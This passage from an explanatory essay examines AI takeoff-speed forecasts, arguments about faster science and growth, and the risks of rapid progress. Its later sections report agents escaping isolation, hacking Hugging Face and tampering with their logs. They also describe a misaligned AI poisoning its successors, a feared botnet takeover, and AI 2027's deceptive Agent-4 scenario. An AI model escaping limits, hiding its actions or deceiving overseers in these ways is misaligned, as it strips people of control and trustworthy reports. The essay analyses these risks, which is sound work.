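| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer but 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best researcher, with the same advantages in speed and number | 25 | 19 |
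| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | Surpasses the best professional in every cognitive task by twice as much as the best surpasses the median | 2,000 | – |

These factors compare progress with what people alone could achieve at the same stage, after the easier improvements have been made. A factor of 250 therefore doesn't mean software improves at 250 times the reference pace. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives the extreme case of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times but makes very little progress because software is almost at its limit.

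The step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one shows how the forecast turns research years into calendar time. People alone would need 19 years. With a constant speed-up of 25, AI would take 0.76 years (19 ÷ 25), and with a constant 250 it would take 0.076 years. The factor actually rises between those values as AI improves. If it rises exponentially with the share of the work completed, the time is:

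19/25 × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) = 0.76 × 0.39 ≈ 0.3 years

This matches the 0.3 years (about three and a half months) that Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their simulation. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the last step, which would take people alone 95 years.

The three steps have medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months. The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The median total is longer than the sum of the medians because each step has some chance of taking many years, and one slow step is enough to make the whole takeoff slow. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

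The 19 years come from a few guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Total research must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 to get from median to best. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, so the total must grow by another factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more.

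If getting from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19 for the next step, and the calendar time would rise from 0.3 years to 0.9. Nobody has built either system, so there is little evidence for choosing between 5 and 10.

The speed-up factors also depend on judgement. For a superhuman AI researcher, adding up the separate sources of speed-up gave the 417 mentioned earlier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. To go from 25 to 250, they used a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The respondents thought that the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run would make progress about 3.25 times as fast as the median researchers' judgement. Two jumps of that size multiply the speed by about 10. The method assumes that differences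 among people at one company continue at the same rate far beyond the best of them.

A factor of 2,000 also seems to conflict with the limit set by tasks that AI can't speed up, because it requires that less than 0.05% of the work stay at its old speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI with better judgement could choose much more valuable experiments, so progress could accelerate even if each experiment took as long as before. This avoids the simple limit, but they also assume that AI's judgement alone can become at least 1,000 times as productive as the best people's, which no one has tested.

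Four professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave longer estimates for the first step, with a combined median of 0.55 years instead of 0.3. Three of them also forecast the second step and gave one year instead of 0.3. They still expected AI to get from coding to superhuman research judgement within a couple of years, although they too had little data.

### A slower forecast from the same group

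In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that covers both timelines and takeoff. In this model, takeoff starts from an automated coder, which can replace all of a company's programmers but doesn't have to be as fast or as numerous as the superhuman coder. This starting level is easier to reach, so AI has further to go from there to the later levels. The model also lets the supply of chips keep growing.

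Much of the new model depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland recalls on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only perhaps 15 times, because programmers can't replace the chips that experiments need. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it could keep speeding up research after extra coding labour no longer helps.

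The model has its own version of the contest between better researchers and harder problems. When software becomes ten times as efficient, better taste multiplies research effort by 10^m. The total research needed for the next tenfold gain also grows, by a factor of 10^d. If taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes this many times as long as the last:

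2^(d/m − 1)

With Lifland's median values, m is 0.248 and d is 0.315. A tenfold improvement in software multiplies research effort by about 1.8, but the next tenfold improvement requires about 2.1 times as much research in total. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.2 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. In the forecast for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

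Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in 2025 that Davidson's r was too low, because it mostly measures how little compute new software needs to match old results and gives too little weight to abilities that older methods could never reach. But their central estimate is now below his. Most of the change seems to come from a lower estimate of how fast research taste improves, which they based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills. Whether taste improves at a similar rate is uncertain.

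Lifland's median values don't rule out a rapid takeoff. In 38% of his simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling shorter than the last, and in 17% they do so at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*. When taste isn't enough, AI can still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power, but more slowly.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, because AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and researchers could move to work that needs fewer experiments. In the later interview, he gave a median of two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten.

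Lifland also warns against calculating the length of takeoff by subtracting median dates. His median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches the top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2, 6 or 14 years, and AGI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 10 years later. The median wait for the coder is 6 years and the median gap is 2. But the median arrival time for AGI across the nine combinations is 12 years, so subtracting the coder's median from AGI's gives a gap of 6 years, three times the true median.

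The date at which takeoff starts is uncertain too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one setting in the AI Futures Model controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and that changing it could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating this date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, though the forecasters still set most of the inputs by judgement.

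The same 2026 revision also added to the model the training runs that companies need before they can use improved software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and slows takeoff somewhat overall. Lifland's estimate of how quickly research taste improves also rose by about 10% after he saw early results from a test of AI systems' judgement, and this change speeds takeoff up. All the forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so takeoff would take longer if governments or companies slowed development.

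Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the update, adjusted his simulations to cover effects that the model leaves out. In a quarter of the runs, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that matches the top experts, to allow for unknown delays between research steps. In most runs, he set a maximum of two, five or ten years, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. He chose these limits by judgement, and they determine much of what his forecast implies about extreme takeoffs.

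Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines. He didn't expect much direct evidence about takeoff in the following year, and he thought the choice of model mattered more than new estimates of its inputs.

### Why the estimates can't simply be averaged

The main estimates use different starting and ending levels, and some give a median while others give the chance of meeting a deadline.

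| Source | Start | End | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median 3 years | Full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of AI research tasks | AI could do all of them | Median 5 years | The same gap, but the clock starts earlier |
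| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | AGI multiplies software research effort more than tenfold |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | AI's speed-up factor rises from 5 to 2,000 without extra chips |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's settings, 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years | Progress depends on research taste and on chips that AI doesn't help to make |
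| Lifland in AXRP, 2026 | Automated coder | AI that matches top experts | Median 1.25 years | Model results adjusted by judgement |
| Lifland in AXRP, 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 20% chance of more than about 10 | Model results adjusted by judgement |

Averaging the medians would combine periods that overlap. A superhuman coder would probably arrive partway through Davidson's transition from 20% to 100% of tasks, so his three years and the one year from *AI 2027* may partly overlap. The definitions of similar levels can also differ. Davidson's AGI does all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, while Lifland's equivalent has to match the top experts.

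The estimates also describe different scenarios. The one-year forecast from *AI 2027* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, an early date that is more likely if AI research is easy to automate. In the AI Futures Model, progress accelerates at least as much as in that forecast in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo doubts that an early start must mean a fast takeoff. He thinks automated research could advance extremely fast if it arrives later, because companies will have far more computing power by then.

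The seven rows aren't independent opinions either. Lifland contributed to four of them, and the speed-up factors in *AI 2027* draw partly on a survey of five researchers that Davidson and Houlden also used. Only two rows cover the same interval, from an automated coder to superintelligence, and they differ mainly because Lifland adjusted his own model's output.

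## Whether science and the economy would keep up

If AI made a decade of progress in a year, medicine, energy and living standards wouldn't automatically do the same. A company can copy better software to its data centres in minutes, but testing a new drug on patients or building a power station takes years.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technology as a whole would speed up anyway. They predict that AI able to do researchers' work will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless the world agrees to slow AI down. They expect that decade to start soon after AI contributes as much to research as people do, which they think will probably happen within twenty years.

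### A century of technology in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Forethought measures research effort from AI as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. The cost of running AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could multiply research effort from AI by 25 each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

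At first this makes little difference, because AI starts out doing much less research than people. Suppose it does 1% as much, and both amounts keep growing at these rates.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | 21 times |

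Companies would use much of their AI for other work, and Forethought assumes only that a significant fraction of it does research. The exact fraction affects the timing less than one might expect. If research got 1% of AI capacity instead of all of it, 25-fold annual growth would make up the difference in about 17 months.

The next step is from research effort to technology. Forethought uses the same growth equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI software, but for the whole economy. It sets λ, the exponent on research effort, at 0.75, and β, which describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, at 2.4. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the years 1930 to 2015. With research effort growing 4% a year, technology improves steadily at:

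0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year

This is growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. At that rate, the economy becomes about 3.5 times as productive over a century.

By the same numbers, the returns to research effort for technology as a whole are about 0.31 (0.75 ÷ 2.4), far below the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI software. Better technology in general would therefore not set off an accelerating loop of its own, so the acceleration has to come from the growing supply of AI researchers.

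To fit a century into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast for ten years. Forethought calculates the research effort this takes:

10^(1/0.75) × 1.4^10 ≈ 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

Research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast. It then has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers use up the easier ideas ten times as quickly. Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year.

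In Forethought's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. Forethought calculates that this would bring more than 300 years of technological progress. In the aggressive scenario, which includes the software loop, effort grows 25-fold a year.

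The conservative scenario is less cautious than its name suggests, because it assumes that software efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year for ten years while training runs stay the same size. Some past efficiency gains appeared only in larger runs. But the scenario also leaves a large margin, with thousands of times more effort than the 620-fold increase requires.

### From research effort to technology

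Solving Forethought's equation in continuous time gives slightly less progress, about 80 years' worth if effort doubles every year and about 280 if it grows fivefold. The shape of the equation matters much more than this choice of method. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. The conservative scenario extends the relationship they found to a ten-million-fold increase in ten years.

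In a footnote, Forethought tries a different equation, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the original rate.

But growth reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, growth averages about 10.6%, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress instead of 100. This version also doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find. Forethought accepts that on these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear".

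Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to handle them. Forethought accounts for this by weighting thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%, based on labour's share of research spending in the United States. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, AI thinking has to jump 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, then grow 57% a year instead of 40%. That is about 7,400-fold growth over ten years, close to the 10,000-fold that Forethought allows for.

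Forethought then compares this requirement with a ten-billion-fold increase in AI effort. Its own conservative scenario gives only a ten-million-fold increase, though that is still a thousand times the requirement.

That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, so extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though less and less efficiently. If σ were 0.5 and the physical inputs stayed fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade would produce roughly 18 years of progress. Fitting a century of progress into the decade would require a σ of at least about 0.8. The two earlier estimates of σ for AI research alone were 2.58 and roughly zero, so it isn't safe to assume that σ for science as a whole is above 0.8.

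Forethought replies that physical inputs would grow. Companies would have strong reasons to buy more equipment, and AI could direct people to run more experiments until robots took over that work. AI could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. This is a good argument that science would speed up a lot, but speeding it up tenfold for a whole decade also depends on how fast people can build the equipment.

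### Biology and the "compressed 21st century"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower prediction. He guessed that powerful AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival, which he called the "compressed 21st century". By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

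Amodei bases his case on how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries also could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general.

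Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because many of them don't depend on one another and could be pursued in parallel. He doubts that it could make a century of progress in one year, since cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, even though that is also at least a hundred times the normal pace. Fixed delays matter less over the longer period. A year-long round of experiments would use up a one-year period but only a tenth of a decade.

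The examples behind the prediction are uneven. Amodei thinks reductions of 95% or more in cancer deaths are possible, and notes that death rates have fallen about 2% a year for several decades. At that pace, they would fall by about 64% in fifty years and 87% in a century. A 95% reduction would require about 150 years of progress at the present pace, or a few unusually good treatments.

Clinical trials are a larger obstacle. A hypothetical drug might need four years of discovery and eight years of trials. If AI cuts discovery to five months, almost ten times as fast, the drug still takes 8.4 years instead of 12, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast. Any large further speedup would have to come from shorter trials.

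| Length of trials | Total time with five months of discovery | Speed-up compared with 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| 4 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.5 |

A long delay needn't reduce the number of drugs that eventually arrive. Suppose AI produces ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals can test them all. With eight-year trials, patients get new drugs at the old rate for 8.4 years and then at ten times that rate. The first decade then brings about 24 years' worth of new drugs, compared with about 87 years' worth if trials take one year. Forethought likewise says that fixed delays would postpone its century of progress without cancelling it, but an eight-year delay would take up most of the decade.

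Amodei expected trials to become much shorter because AI would find better drugs. Many trials are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect any benefit. When a treatment works very well, they can detect the benefit sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thought about a year would be realistic for a drug.

In his later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei puts more of the burden on regulators. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He still expects stronger drugs to need smaller trials, but warns that AI will "simply jam or overload this system" unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dosage, and for trials that use simulated patients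 in place of some of the comparison group.

The forecast of a compressed century therefore depends partly on legislators and regulators, and Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act. Better predictions of toxicity could replace some animal tests, but researchers would first have to run separate trials to show that the predictions are accurate in people.

### Fast and slow fields

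According to Forethought, mathematics, computer science and computational biology should speed up most because researchers can make progress there by reasoning or simulation. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, for example. Drug development and high-energy physics should speed up less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments.

More intelligence may not be enough for science to keep up. Amodei points out that particle physicists already have many theories but lack the data to choose between them. A much cleverer physicist might still have to wait for a larger particle accelerator, though AI could help design and build it. In chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow exponentially, even a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.

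In the slow fields, simulation could replace some experiments with faster computation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures. Forethought estimates that experiments would have taken about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold mainly gives a protein's final shape, while experiments can also reveal other properties that matter for drugs. So it greatly sped up one step in drug development but left the later steps, including trials, mostly unchanged.

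Amodei expects physical limits to loosen over time. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help build instruments to collect missing data. This suggests that progress would be uneven in the first years after powerful AI, and that the experimental sciences would advance faster once they had better tools.

Some delays are procedural rather than scientific. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Forethought suggests this may be why the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, despite the pandemic. A month adds little to an eight-year process, but it would be a large part of a two-month one.

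### The time it takes to adopt a technology

An invention changes little until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on the economy will take decades to arrive. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve its methods quickly, but firms still have to reorganise work, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

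Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison for AI is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor in the same building. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors and changed how people worked, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar changes with AI.

They expect adoption to be slowest where errors can do serious harm. One of their examples is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool for longer, even if it is much better.

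The electricity comparison has a weakness. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, but AI that can do all cognitive work could plan the reorganisation, write the new software and train the staff. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027* that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger AI exists, and that such AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. The two groups still disagree about how likely that is. The case for slow adoption is therefore stronger for AI that helps workers than for AI that can replace whole organisations.

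### Factories that build factories

Forethought thinks robots could eventually remove much of the delay in the physical economy. Today, a company that buys more machines also needs more people to run them, so the shortage of labour limits growth. If AI and robots could do almost all skilled work, they could mine materials, build factories and make more robots. Forethought calls the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". This growth would also supply more chips and electricity for AI.

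Forethought uses present construction times to estimate how fast automated factories could multiply. High-tech factories and power stations take about one to three years to build, excluding time for permits, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. If automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on expansion, their number would grow 1.75-fold every two years, or double about every two and a half years.

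Robots could multiply faster if buyers reinvested the profits. A humanoid robot now costs about $100,000. Forethought supposes that, by working almost around the clock, it could do five times as much as a worker earning $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would earn $225,000 a year and pay for itself in under six months.

Much of this depends on the robot having useful work all day and night. If it did only as much as one human worker, it would earn $25,000 a year after costs and take four years to pay for itself. Wages for such work would also fall as robots became common, lowering the return further. But robots should become much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If robots followed the same curve, producing 100,000 times as many as the world has built so far would cut their price to about $2,500.

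Today's general-purpose robots can't do this work. Forethought compares their dexterity in everyday settings to that of "an extremely drunk person", though it says they are improving quickly. People would therefore have to build the first generations of capable robots, and Forethought expects growth to start gradually. This is a problem for the fastest forecasts, because the century of technology is supposed to produce the robots, but research outside the purely digital fields would need robots to reach full speed. In the early years, both robot production and this research would still be limited by how much physical work people could do.

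Raw materials could also slow the expansion. In Forethought's example, using solar power to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would require about 20 billion tonnes of copper at present rates of use, while known and estimated undiscovered resources come to about 6.6 billion. Forethought replies that better mining could extract copper from ordinary rock and that engineers could find substitutes. Both are possible, but they would take longer than improvements in software.

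Robots also don't remove the need for permits. Forethought expects competition to solve this, since a country that waived permits would soon have most of the world's industry, and others would feel pressure to follow. That makes a worldwide ban unlikely to last, but governments might still not give up control of land, power and safety within a year or two.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists' forecasts vary mainly because they assume very different kinds of AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 4.6%, by average cost savings of about 14%. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated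 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years.

Forethought's scenario of a century of progress in a decade would raise productivity by about 250% over that decade. Acemoglu's calculation covers tasks that AI takes over in the existing economy and leaves out new science, so it would miss an acceleration of research. It is a reasonable estimate for AI that saves some time in offices, but is of little use for estimating the effects of AI that can replace scientists.

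Fast technological progress can also have a small effect on measured growth. When a product becomes much cheaper and people don't buy much more of it, its share of spending falls. American agriculture became far more productive during the twentieth century and now supplies less than 1% of the country's output. Sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy, a related effect that economists call Baumol's cost disease.

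Suppose, for example, that productivity grows 30% a year in industries that account for 20% of spending, and 1% everywhere else. Overall productivity then grows 6.8% a year. If the fast industries' share of spending falls to 5%, overall growth drops to about 2.5%, even though productivity in those industries still grows 30% a year. Forethought therefore prefers to measure its industrial explosion in goods, buildings and infrastructure rather than in economic output.

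In 2024, Amodei was also less confident about economic growth than about biology, because economies involve more human constraints. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, if the population stayed the same. He said such growth would not happen by default. By 2026, he thought AI that does most cognitive tasks far better than people could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth", and he worried more about how to share it.

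The 2026 figures from AI companies described earlier show that activity can rise much more than results. At Anthropic, merged code rose eightfold while the pace of progress only about doubled. Other industries will probably find it harder to turn extra activity into results, because AI companies know the technology best and can test most of their work on a computer.

If merged code measured research effort, an eightfold rise that doubled the pace of progress would imply an exponent of one-third (8^(1/3) = 2), instead of Forethought's 0.75. Progress ten times as fast would then require 1,000 times as much effort, rather than 21.5 times. Merged code probably overstates the rise in research effort, so the true exponent could be much higher. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI effort would grow a thousandfold in a little over four years.

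## What very short timescales could lead to

If AI made a decade of progress in a year, voters, officials and company boards would still need about as long as they do now to understand a problem and agree on a response. Most of the outcomes people hope for or fear could also follow from slower progress, but faster progress would bring the benefits sooner and leave less time to prevent or repair the harms.

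### The last century in ten years

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in a decade. To show what that might be like, they imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon by mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with the atomic bomb.

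At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have decided how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. They actually had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing a naval blockade, which would have shrunk to about 14 hours.

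If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. People then have a tenth of the usual time to notice a new weapon, argue about it and agree on rules.

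The second version is closer to a fast takeoff, because elections and treaty talks wouldn't run ten times as fast. But it leaves out help from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might improve decisions a lot, though human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. An AI adviser could write an excellent briefing in a second, but a president would need time to read it, question it and win over allies.

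They also argue that not everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Aligned superintelligence could solve many problems, but some would arise before it existed. They think agreements to share power have to come before an intelligence explosion, because whoever came out ahead would have little reason to sign one afterwards.

### Benefits that arrive sooner

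Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, along with technologies such as manufacturing that assembles products atom by atom. Slower AI progress would eventually help deliver the same things, so the benefit of speed is that people get them earlier.

The speed of AI progress matters a great deal to people who are ill now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

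Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a cure is 20 years away. If AI brought the cure forward to five years away, it would save 1.5 million lives. Slowing AI enough to delay the cure by a year would mean 100,000 more deaths. Anyone who wants slower progress has to accept losses of this kind. The main argument for accepting them is that human extinction would be permanent, while a delayed cure would still help everyone who falls ill after it arrives.

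### Attack and defence at different speeds

The first of three risks that Chan and colleagues describe is that AI capabilities could grow faster than society can steer them or adapt to them. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

If AI cuts a vaccine's design time from ten months to one, but manufacturing and distribution still take a year, the whole response takes 13 months instead of 22. Defence is then only 1.7 times as fast, even though design is ten times as fast. An attacker would also need laboratory work to make the first virus, so the attacker's advantage is smaller than it would be if only design took time. But the attacker has to succeed only once and doesn't need to reach every patient.

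Computer security should be more balanced, because defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses as quickly as attackers find them. But Chan and colleagues note that human procedures could slow the defenders. A hospital might take weeks to install a fix that an AI system wrote in minutes.

AI that can help build biological weapons might appear before companies have adequate safeguards against misuse. If a safeguard is six months late, AI makes half a year's worth of progress in the meantime at the reference pace, but five years' worth at ten times that pace. By then, the safeguard may no longer work on the systems in use. A talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, adds that the fastest progress might come just as AI is gaining new and extremely dangerous abilities.

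### Oversight when AI does the research

The second risk is that people lose control of highly capable AI systems. As AI takes over research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI to oversee other AI, and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system might "poison" the development of its successors, for instance by training them to share its aims.

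An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can already escape the limits a company sets. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since been investigating tens of thousands of cases of questionable behaviour by their models, most of which caused no known harm in the real world.

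Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this timeframe. The July incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate against instructions, but weaker evidence about how much damage they could soon do.

A company could hand all its research to AI and lose track of it even without an intelligence explosion, but faster progress makes every check go out of date sooner. If a safety team needs a month to examine a new system, a company moving at ten times the reference pace will make ten months' worth of progress before the team finishes, unless the company waits for the result.

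### Leads, delays and power

Chan and colleagues' third risk is that an intelligence explosion could erode the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government. These checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Speed matters because it turns a short lead into a large gap in ability.

| Calendar time | Progress at 2 times the reference pace | At 10 times | At 120 times |
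|---|---|---|---|
| One month to test a system | 2 months | 10 months | 10 years |
| Three-month lead over a rival | 6 months | 30 months | 30 years |
| Two years to pass a law | 4 years | 20 years | 240 years |

If a rival three months behind the leader follows the same path, it still reaches each level three months later. But if progress is 10 times faster, the leader's systems are always ahead by what would once have been 30 months of progress. Whatever the speed-up, the leader can pause for only three months to work on safety without falling behind, and at higher speeds it gives up a much larger advantage if it does.

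What the bottom row describes would probably never happen in full, because even at a factor of 10, software could reach Davidson and Houlden's estimated ceiling before a two-year law took effect. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first or threaten to. Outside cyberspace, the leader would also have to build new weapons, which could give rivals time to respond.

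Chan and colleagues also worry about small groups within a country. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, if a government automates its main functions, a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of fewer people. That could also happen if progress were slow, but courts and legislatures would have more time to build safeguards.

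### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* combines these risks in one story. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. The company's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and intends to make its successor serve its own aims. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind. The story has two endings, depending on whether a small committee of company leaders and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4.

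In the "race" ending, the committee chooses quick fixes and carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. Officials come to trust the successor and give it more and more control over the economy and the armed forces. The successor makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who establish that it has been deceiving people. The company shuts it down and returns to a weaker design whose reasoning people can read. The US government pools the computing power of American AI companies to protect the country's lead. The company then builds superintelligence that does what its overseers want. The United States and China reach an agreement, and most people become very rich, but the committee holds enormous power.

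The endings part on one vote, but the good ending also needs several assumptions to hold:

- Researchers can make AI safe within months once they are able to read its reasoning.
- Pooled computing power makes up for the time that the slowdown costs.
- The few people in charge don't use superintelligence to take power for themselves.

If alignment needed ten years of research, the slowdown would fail too, though later. If alignment were easy, the quick fixes could be enough and the race ending might never happen.

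Both endings also assume an extremely fast takeoff, which is why a single decision matters so much. At a year of progress per week, the two-month lead amounts to almost nine years of progress. If Agent-4 had only doubled the speed of research, the same lead would amount to four months of progress. The company would have had much more time to discover the problem, and later committees could have corrected a bad vote.

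### Why the effects could be milder

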